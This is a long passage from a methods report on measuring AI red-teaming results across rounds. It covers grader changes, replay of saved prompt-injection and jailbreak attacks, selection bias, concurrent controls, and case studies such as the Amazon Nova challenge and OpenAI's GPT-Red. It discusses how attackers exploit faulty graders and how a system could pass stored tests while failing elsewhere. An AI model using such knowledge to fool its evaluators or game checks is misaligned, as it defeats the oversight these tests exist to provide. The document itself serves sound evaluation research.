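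Human marks can also bring two graders onto a common scale. One version change in Sunkavalli's study lowered the average essay mark by 133 points. Calibrating each version on 100 essays with human marks reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average. The correction helped much less with individual essays. Across all the models, the typical error fell only from 191 to 160 points, because the models' judgments of which essays were good still differed from people's.

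Sometimes testers can't rescore an earlier round, for example because the new grader needs a record of the tools an agent used and the old transcripts lack one. The testers then mark a break in the series and report separate rates before and after it. They also need to report any change in the definition of success. They can still rescore earlier rounds by the new definition, but the resulting change in those rounds' rates isn't a correction of mistakes, because the new rates estimate something else.

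### Human labels from every round

A bridge set from round 1 shows how the graders score the old target's responses, but they may score round 2 responses differently. A grader's reliability depends on the target, the type of attack and, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* found, the subject of the request. Scoring round 2 with the old grader as well provides a check. If the shift between the two graders' scores is very different from the shift on the bridge set, at least one grader's pattern of mistakes has changed. This comparison can't reveal a new mistake that both graders make, so people have to review responses to find it.

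People should therefore label a fresh sample of flagged and unflagged transcripts from every round. *RedDarwin* (2026), a study of automated attacks, had two people label 100 responses that its grader had scored. The grader counted 47% as successes, and the two people counted 42% and 45%. Each person agreed with the grader on at least 95 responses. That is good agreement, but the gaps of two to five points in the success rate are about as large as the apparent improvement in the invented engagement. The two people also differed from each other by three points, so human labels need clear written criteria too.

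### What rescoring cannot repair

Rescoring changes the labels on old attacks but not the attacks themselves, which matters whenever attackers see the grader's verdicts. In round 1 of the invented engagement, the old grader counted 55 attacks as successes that the new one rejects. Attackers who saw those successes would often have moved on to another goal. If they had seen failures, they might have kept trying and eventually succeeded. Others might have built on the 9 attacks that only the new grader counts as successes.

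The rescored rate of 8.9% therefore describes attacks made with the old grader's feedback. The attackers might have done better with the new grader's feedback, which they had in round 2. If so, the comparison understates how vulnerable the old version was, and the update may have helped more than the rates suggest. *ATTCK-R* (2026) acknowledges the same problem within a single conversation. Its automated attacker plans each turn using the grader's verdict on the last one, so one wrong verdict can redirect the rest of the conversation. Stored transcripts don't include the attacks that the new grader's feedback would have led to, so testers would have to attack the old version again with the new grader. The problem does not arise if the attackers work through a fixed list and never see the verdicts.

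Feedback from a fixed grader also lets attackers learn which responses it accepts, including harmless ones. Suppose the grader at first passes 5% of failed attacks, then 10% once attackers learn to produce more of the responses that fool it. The measured success rate would rise from 13.5% to 18% even though the target was no more vulnerable. The share of recorded successes that are real would fall from two thirds to a half. People labelling 100 recorded successes from each round would have about a two in three chance of detecting that fall.

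Revising the grader between rounds limits how long attackers can exploit a weakness in it, but testers have to notice the weakness first, and the grader that guided the attacks is a poor way to find it. *REPRO* (2026) reports success rates of 100% for an automated attacker and notes that checking results with the grader that guided the search cannot bound the share of false successes. It recommends using a separate grader that is not involved in the search and having humans label a sample.

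### Grading in three red-team evaluations

In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) used a jury of three models from different companies to grade an automated attacker. One model graded each response against a checklist, another criticised the grades and the third defended the response. After two rounds of debate, a majority vote decided each checklist item. The researchers kept the models, the number of debate rounds, the checklists and the threshold the same throughout the main experiments. They stored the jury's configuration with every run so that others could repeat the grading without the attack software.

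They also tested the jury on 34 responses with human labels before the experiments. In the main text, they describe this as a check on a jury they had already chosen, which also helped set the threshold, but in an appendix they say it helped settle the choice of models too. The jury caught 19 of the 20 real successes but also counted 5 of the 14 failures as successes, a false positive rate of about 36%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 61%. Freezing the jury kept this weakness in place for all the experiments. If the jury counted 36% of failures as successes, independently each time, an attacker who made three attempts at the final stage and failed every time would appear to succeed about 74% of the time. However, the 14 failures may have been unusually difficult to grade, and Shen and colleagues present the test only as a sanity check.

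In Shen and colleagues' results, the success rate also depended heavily on the criterion. Each run included 42 attacks, one for each of seven goals on each of six models. Between 97.6% and 100% succeeded if a response had to meet only one of three critical requirements, and between 66.7% and 78.6% if it had to meet all three. The stricter rate varied by 12 points across three runs with identical settings, so freezing the grader doesn't make a single small run reliable. The jury's scores also guided the attacker, and one of the target models was on the jury. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound for attackers who can't see the grading.

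In *OpenART Arena*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the task and its grading program fixed while an automated attacker changed an AI agent's environment, such as its files, tools and memory. They call each attempt a round, but the target model also stays the same between attempts, so the whole series would count as one round in per-round freezing.

The researchers accepted a grading program only if it gave the right verdict on prepared examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. People then audited a sample of the programs and found 99.3% correct. If that share holds for all 10,513 scenarios, about 74 have a faulty grader, and an attacker guided by a faulty grader's feedback could exploit the same fault repeatedly. An attack counted in the final results only if a language model, GLM-5.2, also confirmed it. This check was partly independent because the program supplied the feedback during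 the search, but it was less independent for agents that ran on GLM-5.2 itself. Chen and colleagues stored the grading rules, the validation report and hashes of the files with each scenario, so a later tester can confirm that the grader is the same.

A 2025 competition for attacks on AI agents let human attackers appeal the grader's decisions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people against 22 models, with more than 62,000 successes. The competition judged each attempt with a program, a majority vote of three language models, or both, depending on the scenario. Participants whose attempts failed could submit a limited number of appeals each day to a stronger reasoning model. If that model rejected the appeal, they could ask the UK AI Security Institute for a human decision.

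An appeals procedure is compatible with a frozen grader if the testers fix its rules in advance and treat it as part of the grader. But this one could correct only successes wrongly graded as failures, because participants competed for prizes and had no reason to appeal against a false success. Appeals could therefore raise the success rate but never lower it. They also helped most when a participant was willing to argue.

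Zou and colleagues read a sample of the submissions and found some that the automatic graders had wrongly counted as successes. In one scenario, the agent was not supposed to write in French, and an attempt passed because the agent had repeated a single French word that resembles an English one. In another, an attempt should have passed only if the agent knowingly overcharged for insulin, but some participants had convinced it that the price was legitimate. In others, the participant had supplied the forbidden text in disguised form. The researchers blame some of these errors on criteria that didn't cover unusual cases, and recommend more testing before future competitions.

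Zou and colleagues used a stricter grader for the benchmark they built from the competition. Its instructions exclude cases in which the user supplied the forbidden content or tricked an agent into breaking a rule it was supposed to break knowingly. Testers would make corrections like these between rounds. The competition's success rates and the benchmark's therefore come from different graders. To compare them, testers would first need to score a random sample of the competition's attempts, including the failures, with the stricter grader.

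## Does replaying old attacks show that an updated model is safer?

Replay means sending attacks saved from an earlier test to a later version of the model. It needs no new attackers, and a program can repeat it after every update.

If a saved attack still makes the new version do something forbidden, and a person has checked the transcript, the fault persists. A failed replay is much weaker evidence that the fault is gone, because the attack may have worked only some of the time, like many of those that the Gray Swan organisers reran. An attack that works on 30% of tries will fail three times in a row about a third of the time. The chance of an unbroken run of failures drops below 5% only after nine tries, or after 59 for an attack that works on 5% of tries. Even then, testers know only that this attack has stopped working, and a slightly different one may still succeed.

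The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, measured how repeated attempts affect the success rate of attacks that hijack an AI agent through instructions planted in the data it reads. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), CAISI reported that the average success rate over five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt per attack to 80% with 25. More than half of the cases that would have counted as failures after one attempt therefore succeeded at least once in 25.

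Multi-turn attacks are harder to replay because the attacker wrote the later turns in response to the old version's replies, and the new version may reply differently. Dziemian and colleagues avoided this problem in the Gray Swan competition by keeping the conversation the same up to the point where the attack was introduced.

### Why an unchanged model seems to improve

Replaying saved attacks against only the new version can exaggerate the improvement, because the testers saved attacks that happened to succeed against the old version. Suppose they saved 100 attacks that each succeeded once against the old version, but each succeeds on only 30% of tries. If they replay the attacks against both versions, about 30 succeed against the old version and 24 against the new one, so the update cut the success rate by about 6 percentage points. Comparing the 24 successes with the original 100 would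 suggest a drop of 76 points, but about 70 of those points come from the way the testers chose the attacks.

Failed attacks that nobody saved would make up for the 70 missing successes. At a success rate of 30%, collecting 100 successes takes about 333 attacks, of which 233 fail. Replaying all 333 against the same version would give about 100 successes again, with about 30 from the attacks that first succeeded and 70 from those that first failed. Replaying only the original successes leaves out the attacks that failed by chance the first time, so the success rate falls even if the model hasn't changed, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

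Testers therefore need to replay the attacks on the old version too, as a control. If they expect to lose access to it, they can repeat every saved attack several times before the update and leave the original success out of the count.

It also needs several tries per attack. With one try each, the 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With ten tries each, the margin is about 4 points. As with canary prompts, extra tries don't make up for a small or narrow set of attacks.

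Real attacks are not all equally reliable, and the reliable ones are more likely to end up in the saved set. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 attacks succeed on 55% of tries and the other 900 on 5%. The first test gives about 100 successes, a rate of 10%. Of those, 55 come from the reliable group and 45 from the unreliable one, so a replay against the same version succeeds about 32.5% of the time. In general, if p is an attack's chance of success, the expected replay rate on an unchanged target is

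E(p²) / E(p),

which is higher than the original rate E(p) whenever attacks differ in reliability. A replay rate is therefore not comparable with the attack success rate from the original test either. In the Gray Swan competition, 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. When Dziemian and colleagues later ran 2,679 saved successes from all 13 models against it, 45% worked.

Saved successes also include attacks that the grader wrongly marked as successful. If the testers in the invented engagement saved all 135 successes from round 1, a third of the set would be false alarms. A person should therefore check each transcript before the attack goes into the set.

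Developers face the same selection effect when they build tests from their models' past failures. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI says it built one set of tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A new model could do better on such a set than the models whose failures supplied the cases, even if it were no safer overall.

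Replaying only the attacks that worked on the old version also can't reveal attacks that failed on it but work on the new one. Capability tests show that updates can break things that used to work. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for ways to predict which tasks a model would solve before an update and fail afterwards. In each of three updates, the researchers flagged the 10% of requests that seemed riskiest. Even the better of two warning signals, chosen in hindsight, caught only 40% of the newly failed maths problems in one update and about 30% of the newly failed programming problems in the other two. If attacks are similarly unpredictable, testers can't guess which failed attacks to retry, so they need to add a random sample of them to the replay set.

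### Test sets written against one model

Comparing two models on attacks collected against one of them is unfair to that model, because every attack in the set was selected for having beaten it at least once. Researchers studied this problem in tests of language understanding before it came up in red teaming.

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked people to write sentences that would fool a language model. The model had to decide whether each sentence followed from a passage, contradicted it or did neither, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The test sets included only examples that the model got wrong and whose correct answers other people had confirmed. The writers tried to fool a model called BERT in round 1 and a group of stronger RoBERTa models in rounds 2 and 3. The table gives the accuracy of a BERT and a RoBERTa trained on the same data.

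| Test set | Model the writers tried to fool | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test (SNLI) | none | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| Round 1 | BERT | 0% | 47.6% |
| Round 2 | RoBERTa with extra training | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| Round 3 | RoBERTa with more extra training | 28.8% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa scored slightly higher than BERT on the ordinary test. It scored far higher on the round 1 examples, which were written against BERT so that BERT scored zero by design. It scored lower than BERT on the examples written against models related to RoBERTa. If BERT had been the old version of a product and RoBERTa the update, the round 1 examples would have greatly exaggerated the improvement.

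Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the bias using 18 models. In most of their experiments, they used one model to filter the easy questions out of an existing test, then ranked all the models on the questions that remained. Using a model as the filter never improved its place in the ranking and almost always lowered it. Stronger filters also left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so the hardest sets depended heavily on disputed answers. Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same bias in sets written by people, but they drew no firm conclusion because their 18 models included only two that those writers had targeted. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the targeted model to judge how hard a set is.

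Later researchers have checked for this bias or tried to prevent it. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) collected 4,326 factual questions, keeping a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. They then tested Anthropic's models on the questions, and the low scores suggested that the set was hard for models in general. This check would have exposed a set that was hard only for OpenAI's models, but it could easily miss a moderate bias. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. But Claude left 35% of the questions unanswered, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and was right more often when it did answer.

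In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each of 947 people to one of seven models and collected 10,935 successful attacks. They reran every attack on all seven models, averaged each attack's scores, and kept the 210 best. They then used these to benchmark 34 models, with five tries per attack. To check for bias, they recalculated each model's score without the attacks that people had developed against it. The ranking did not change.

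The selection method probably explains much of this result. An attack had to do well on average across seven models to get into the benchmark, which excluded most attacks that worked only on their original target. A ranking can also stay the same while the scores change, and testers who compare two versions of a model usually want to know how much they differ.

Dziemian and colleagues included an attack's original target in their reruns, which can make a large difference for a robust model. About 67 of the 2,679 saved attacks (2.5%) worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Only 44 attacks in the set had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5, but at least half of those worked again, accounting for at least 22 of the 67 successes. Without those 22, the rate would be about 1.7%. An equally robust successor that happened to resist the 44 attacks could therefore seem about a third harder to break.

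### Which attacks carry over to another model

Attacks that beat robust models tend to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although 25% to 64% worked on more vulnerable models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a similar pattern in the 2025 competition. CAISI, which helped analyse the later competition, also reports the asymmetry as a main finding in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

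Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Part of the explanation may simply be that a robust model stops all but the strongest attacks, and strong attacks work on most targets. The researchers also warn that participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may make attacks seem to carry over more than they otherwise would.

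Because of this asymmetry, replay is better at detecting a general decline than at proving an improvement. If an update has weakened a model overall, attacks that beat the old version will probably work at least as often on the new one, and the replay success rate will rise. If the update has made the model more robust, most of the old attacks will fail, but attackers may still succeed with new ones. Replaying the attacks saved from Qwen3 VL on Opus 4.5 would produce a success rate of zero, yet participants broke Opus 4.5 about 60 times during the competition.

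Old attacks are more informative about a closely related model than about an unrelated one. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had similar patterns of vulnerability. An updated model is usually closely related to the old version, so attacks used against the old version are a reasonable place to start looking for faults in the new one.

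The Gray Swan reruns include one comparison between generations of a model. The saved attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was in the competition, and 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not. This comparison is unfair to the older model because the set includes attacks that had already worked on it. There are at most 369 of these among the 2,679 attacks, since the set contains at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. Even if all 369 worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none worked on Gemini 3 Pro, the remaining attacks would have succeeded about 36% of the time on the older model and 19% on the newer one. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore more resistant to attacks collected from other models, though this doesn't show how it would do against attacks developed for it.

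The same bias can also make a difference look smaller than it is. Kimi K2 competed with its step-by-step reasoning switched on, so the saved attacks include some that beat it in that mode. Even so, they succeeded less often with reasoning on (30%) than with it off (35%), so the real advantage of reasoning is probably larger than 5 percentage points.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Replaying saved attacks shows even less if the developers trained the updated model on them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) calls such training a natural way to make a model more resistant, but warns that hand-written attacks cover a limited range and that a model trained on them may not resist unseen attacks, even in the same scenario.

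Nie and colleagues' results illustrate the limits of this kind of training. Adding round 1 examples to RoBERTa's training data raised its accuracy on unseen examples from the same round from 54.0% to 68.7%. Its accuracy on round 3, whose writers were trying to fool a later model, hardly changed (22.4% before and 22.0% after).

In the extreme case, a system can pass every stored test and fail everywhere else. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) proves this for AI systems that analyse data and revise their own methods. Each revision has to pass a check on stored simulated studies. If the system can read those studies, it can produce a version that makes the same decisions as a trusted method on all of them and wrong decisions on other data. The equivalent in red teaming would be a filter that blocks every saved attack and nothing else. No replayed attack would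 succeed, but an attacker could get past the filter by changing a word.

Even without such a filter, developers select partly for luck if they try many candidate versions on the same attacks and release the one against which the fewest succeed, though this problem is milder. The paper's solution is to generate new studies for every round, after the new version is fixed. The equivalent for a red team is to develop at least some of its attacks after the developers have frozen the version.

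Keeping attacks secret also helps. Bazinska and colleagues withheld their strongest attacks from the public release mainly to prevent misuse, but they also note that this makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the benchmark. The organisers of the Gray Swan competition share each successful attack with the laboratory whose model it beat. This helps the laboratories improve their defences, but a model trained on those attacks can no longer be fairly tested with them.

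An adaptive attack is developed against the model version it is used on. CAISI compared adaptive attacks with older ones on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. The upgrade was much more robust than its predecessor against attacks that researchers had already tested. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against it on randomly selected tasks in a simulated workplace, and tested them on other tasks in the same environment. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments. Because the final tasks were not used to develop the attacks, the selection effect explains little of the increase.

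In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

The Claude upgrade may still have improved security despite the 81%. CAISI gives no figure for the earlier version against attacks developed specifically for it, and that rate might have been higher. *Adversarial NLI* offers a rough comparison of this kind, and it favours the newer model. RoBERTa scored below BERT on the round 2 examples, but those examples had been harder to write. In round 1, 18.3% of the examples people wrote fooled BERT and passed a check by other people. In round 2, only 8.1% fooled the RoBERTa models and passed, even though the writers had up to ten tries per passage instead of five.

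## What can be compared when the model is retrained between rounds?

Between rounds of an engagement, attackers may improve with practice, and developers may retrain the model on the attacks that worked. Both sides changed between every round of a competition Amazon ran in 2025, and the published results show how hard it is to compare scores across rounds.

### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

*Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, by Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, describes a contest between ten university teams. Five teams built automated attackers. The other five built protected coding assistants from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, which Amazon had made for the event. An attack succeeded if the assistant wrote Python code with a security flaw or helped with a cyberattack. A program checked for flaws. If it found none, three cybersecurity experts voted on whether the assistant had helped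 with a cyberattack.

The teams met in three tournaments and a final. In each tournament, every attacker had 200 conversations with every defender, each limited to five prompts and five replies. The 25 pairings produced 5,000 conversations, and each team took part in 1,000 of them. After the first tournament, the attacking teams said they had learned too little about each defender from 200 conversations, so the organisers added a probing phase of 200 unscored conversations per pairing before each later tournament. Teams could rebuild and retrain their systems between tournaments. They could not adjust or retrain them by hand between probing and scored play, although the rules allowed attackers that adapted automatically.

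Four attackers and four defenders reached the final, which began with another tournament. Eight experts then attacked the defenders by hand and chose the winners.

The organisers adjusted success rates before ranking attackers and defenders. They scaled down an attacker's rate if its successful attacks were too similar. They multiplied a defender's rate of successful defence by the fourth power of its usefulness on harmless tasks, measured against the original model. In the first tournament, one defender stopped 87.1% of attacks, the second-best rate of the five, but kept 74.7% of the original model's usefulness. Because 0.747⁴ is about 0.31, its score dropped to 27.1 and it finished fourth.

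The raw attack success rates, averaged from the published results, were as follows.

| | Tournament 1 | Tournament 2 | Tournament 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 31.2% | 32.7% | 26.8% |
| Most successful attacker | 44.2% | 37.7% | 58.7% |
| Other four attackers | 28.0% | 31.5% | 18.8% |
| Against the most robust defender | 9.9% | 13.4% | 14.6% |

Sahai and colleagues report large swings in the rankings from one tournament to the next. They believe this happened because defenders trained on data from earlier tournaments. An attacker that succeeded more often gave defenders more of its attacks to learn from, so it faced targets hardened against it in the next tournament. Defenders that had done badly also had more successful attacks to train on than those that had done well.

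This explanation fits the organisers' observation that simple attacks which had worked in the first tournament seldom worked in the second. But other causes probably contributed. The top two attackers in the second tournament scored 36.4 and 34.9, a difference of 1.5 points, and the standard error of such a difference is about 2 points. The defender that finished fourth in the first tournament could have come second just by regaining its usefulness, without stopping any more attacks. The published tables aren't enough to settle the question, because the teams are anonymous and their labels change between tournaments.

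CTU's *Team AlquistCoder advances to the finals of Amazon Nova AI Challenge* reports that the Czech team came first among defenders in the last round before the final. According to the ACTION Institute, the winning defender was PurpCorn-PLAN from the University of Illinois. The leader may have changed partly because the experts' judgement counted only in the final.

Sahai and colleagues suggest reducing the swings by holding tournaments more often, or keeping the systems online to compete continuously, and ranking teams by a weighted average of several results. This would also give teams less reason to save their best attacks for later. According to Amazon's *Call for Proposals*, the second edition kept the format of five attackers and five defenders. Its schedule was busier, and Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* lists six further tournament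 rounds from March to August 2026 and a final in September.

Averaging results across several versions of the model makes a ranking of teams more stable, but a developer can't use that combined average to tell whether the latest version is safer than the one before.

### What the tournament scores have in common

Scores within one tournament are comparable because every attacker had the same number of conversations with the same five defenders, and every defender faced the same five attackers. The comparison holds only for those opponents. The attacker that finished third in the first tournament could have won if more of the defenders had been weak. It had the highest success rates of any attacker against the two weakest defenders, 63% and 79%, but succeeded in at most 6.5% of its conversations with each of the other three.

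Even within a tournament, a score may reflect more than resistance to attack. In the third tournament, one defender lost 250 of its 1,000 conversations. The results list 119 of these as failures, apparently technical ones, and the totals add up only if each counted as a successful attack. Without those 119 conversations, the attack success rate against this defender would have dropped from 25% to 14.9%, almost the same as the rate for the most robust defender.

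Across tournaments, a team's score reflects its own changes and everyone else's. Between the second and third tournaments, the average attack success rate fell by 6 points, but the most successful attacker's rate rose by 21 points while the average for the other four fell by almost 13. The defenders may have become much more robust to most attacks while one team found something new. Some attackers may also have changed in ways that made them weaker. The scaled scores are even harder to compare because the organisers changed the tests of usefulness after the second tournament.

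The same problem affects a single developer that retrains a model between rounds. Let R(1, old) be the success rate of the round 1 attackers against the old version, and R(2, new) the rate of the more experienced round 2 attackers against the new one. The difference between them has two parts:

R(2, new) − R(1, old) = [R(2, new) − R(2, old)] + [R(2, old) − R(1, old)].

The first bracket is the effect of the update when the round 2 attackers test the model. The second is how much the attackers improved against the old version. To separate the two, the testers need R(2, old), which they can get only by attacking the old version again in round 2.

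### Attacking both versions in the same period

In a concurrent control design, testers keep the old version running in round 2 and randomly assign attackers, or attack sessions, to the old and new versions. For example, suppose they obtain these attack success rates:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% | 18% |
| New version | | 12% |

In round 2, attackers succeeded 12% of the time against the new version and 18% of the time against the old one, so the update made the model 6 points better. Comparing the new version's 12% with the old version's 10% in round 1 would wrongly suggest that the update made the model 2 points worse, because the attackers improved by 8 points between rounds. With 1,000 independent attempts on each version in round 2, the margin of error for the 6-point difference is about 3.1 points. If the testers can make only 1,000 attempts in total and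 split them equally, it is about 4.4 points.

The increase from 10% to 12% still matters to users, who face today's attackers. The new version is slightly easier for those attackers to break than the old one was for the attackers of round 1, but this doesn't mean that the developers should have kept the old version.

Medical researchers have a similar problem in platform trials, which add new treatments partway through and compare them all with a shared control group. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* distinguishes control patients who joined while a treatment was in the trial (concurrent controls) from those who joined before it was added (non-concurrent controls). Pooling the two groups can bias the comparison if standard care or the mix of patients has changed in the meantime, or if a pandemic has begun. In red teaming, the attackers'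 growing skill can bias comparisons between rounds in the same way.

Discarding the earlier patients wastes data, so statisticians have looked for ways to include them. *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (2024) compares methods that model the trend over time with methods that give earlier controls less weight the more they differ from later ones. Estimating a separate difficulty level for each round would not improve the comparison in the example above. Only the old version was tested in round 1, so the round 1 data can't help separate the effect of the update from the trend.

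Attacking an unchanged third model in both rounds could help testers estimate how much the attackers improved, even when the old version of the tested model is no longer available. The result would depend on how the attackers' improvement carries over between targets. Suppose the attackers' success rate was 10% against the old version in round 1 and 12% against the updated version in round 2, while their rate against the third model rose from 5% to 9%. If attackers gained the same number of percentage points against every target, the old version would have reached 14% in round 2, so the update lowered the success rate by 2 points. If their success rate grew by the same factor against every target, the old version would have reached 18%, so the update lowered it by 6 points. Testers can't tell from these data which assumption is right.

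Decisions made partway through can also introduce bias. *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2025) shows that an interim analysis of the first treatment can bias the estimated effect of a second treatment added later, if that estimate reuses earlier controls without a further correction. A related problem arises when a developer retrains because round 1 went badly. The round 1 rate is then more likely than usual to be too high by chance, so comparing a later round with it will tend to make the update look more effective than it is.

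#### When the comparison is fair

Attackers have to be assigned to model versions at random, because those who choose their own target may pick the version they expect to break. It also helps if they don't know which version they are attacking. The Nova organisers shuffled the teams' identities in every tournament for a similar reason.

Random assignment doesn't make attempts by the same person independent. If 20 attackers make 50 attempts each on one version, and the correlation between two attempts by the same attacker is 0.05, each version's 1,000 attempts are worth only

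1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.05) ≈ 290

independent ones. If a separate group attacks each version, the margin of error on the 6-point improvement grows from 3.1 to about 5.8 points. The testers can reduce this problem by having every attacker work on both versions in random order, so that differences in skill largely cancel out.

The attackers also need equal budgets for the two versions, because success rates rise with the number of attempts. Nova fixed the number of conversations, the number of prompts and the length of each message. It also required every system to respond within 45 seconds, so a slow defender couldn't delay attackers indefinitely.

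The old version has to remain available with its original filters and settings, which costs money and requires the developer's cooperation. In Nova, the organisers could have asked every defending team to keep its previous system online as an unscored target. This would have doubled the number of conversations, and the cost of human labelling already limited each pairing to 200.

Information should not pass between attackers working on different versions. Attacks carry over more easily from a robust model to a weaker one than the reverse, so if the new version is more robust, sharing would probably raise the attack success rate more on the old version than on the new one and exaggerate the improvement. Keeping information separate is harder when every attacker works on both versions. One compromise is to give each attacker different goals on the two versions, and to swap the goals for half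 the attackers.

Attackers may also know the old version better because they spent round 1 on it. Some of the 6 points could then come from the new version being unfamiliar. Nova's probing phase suggests letting the attackers practise on the new version before scoring starts. Testers can also recruit some newcomers for round 2 and check whether they find the same difference between the versions.

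Automated attackers make these comparisons much easier, because testers can save them as well as the targets. Wallace and colleagues saved attackers and defenders at several stages of a training run, then tested the attackers against both earlier and later defenders. Later attackers were better at breaking almost every saved defender. Testing saved versions against each other in this way shows how much each side has improved, which the success rate during training does not.

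### A model trained against its own tester

A concurrent control assumes that the attackers are equally well prepared for both versions. This assumption fails when a developer uses the same attacker to train and test the new version.

OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red, published in July 2026, is the clearest example. It started from GPT-5.5 and learned by self-play, in which an attacker and its targets train together. The attacker receives a reward when a target fails, and a target receives one when it resists the attack and completes its original task. GPT-Red practised on earlier models up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

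When OpenAI later ran GPT-Red against successive models in the same scenarios, its success rate fell with each release. But GPT-Red had trained to beat GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 had trained to resist GPT-Red. Both kinds of training would widen the gap in success rate between the two models, even if other attackers succeeded equally often against both. Earlier models had also trained on attacks from weaker predecessors of GPT-Red, so none of them was entirely new to this kind of attacker.

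Wallace and colleagues found that automated attackers specialise. In early trials with only one target, attackers often settled on a narrow range of attacks. The researchers also trained an attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks it had found for one model on the other eight, and many did not work. OpenAI used many different targets to make GPT-Red more versatile, which reduces the problem but can't remove it.

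If GPT-Red can't find a certain kind of attack, GPT-5.6 gets no practice against it, and testing with GPT-Red doesn't reveal the weakness. GPT-Red had less training on images, on attacks that take several turns of conversation, and on requests for forbidden content. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that people still find attacks GPT-Red misses, and that OpenAI uses it alongside human testers.

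OpenAI kept several sets of attacks and tasks out of GPT-5.6's training to test whether its resistance extended beyond those it was trained on. Some of the tests for indirect prompt injection, in which an agent reads planted instructions, were closer to the training than others.

| What OpenAI held out | Who attacked | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The half of GPT-Red's attacks that had worked most often | GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50% and up to 89%, depending on the set |
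| One dataset from each domain, and all agentic coding tasks | GPT-Red | Within the same range |
| The scenarios of the 2025 Gray Swan competition | GPT-Red, with new attacks | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Attacks from that competition | People | None succeeded, apart from one grading error |

GPT-5.6 did worst in the first two tests, partly because OpenAI trained it on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half. Those two results are good evidence that the model learned more than a list of specific attacks. But the attacks in the first three tests still came from GPT-Red, so those tests measure how well the model handles new attacks from a familiar attacker.

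Only the human attacks came from an independent source, and they were old attacks on earlier models, so they have the limits of any replay. The competition's organisers share successful attacks with the developers of the affected models, so the test's independence also depends on whether OpenAI kept these attacks out of training, as it says it did.

Failure rates in such tests can become very low. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of the attacker's direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a rate of 3.77% for indirect injections and notes that independent tests are needed to see how far the results apply elsewhere.

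For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI also trained with the GPT-Red approach, the indirect rate fell to 0.21%. The rate was higher on an outside benchmark built from Gray Swan's competitions, at 8.5% for 15 attempts. At 0.21% per attempt, 15 independent attempts in OpenAI's test would succeed at least once in no more than about 3.1% of scenarios. The two tests used different scenarios as well as different attackers, so Astra's earlier exposure to GPT-Red may explain only part of the gap.

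OpenAI used a better safeguard in Astra's jailbreak tests. It reports that half the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and that the attackers in the multi-turn tests were also held out and differed considerably from those used in training. Testers can also report each version's results separately for familiar attackers, which supplied training data, and unfamiliar ones, which didn't. If the success rate falls from 20% to 2% for the familiar attacker but only from 20% to 12% for the unfamiliar one, most of the improvement against the familiar attacker doesn't carry over to the other.

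Once developers train a model on an attacker's attacks, that attacker is no longer an independent test of the model. To test later versions, the developers need a new held-out attacker or one whose attacks they never see. Nova's defenders also trained on their opponents' past attacks, but they did not control the attackers, which could change before the next tournament.

### Separating a filter from the model behind it

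Developers may add or retrain a filter when they update the model. A test of the whole system shows whether it became harder to attack, but not which component caused the change.

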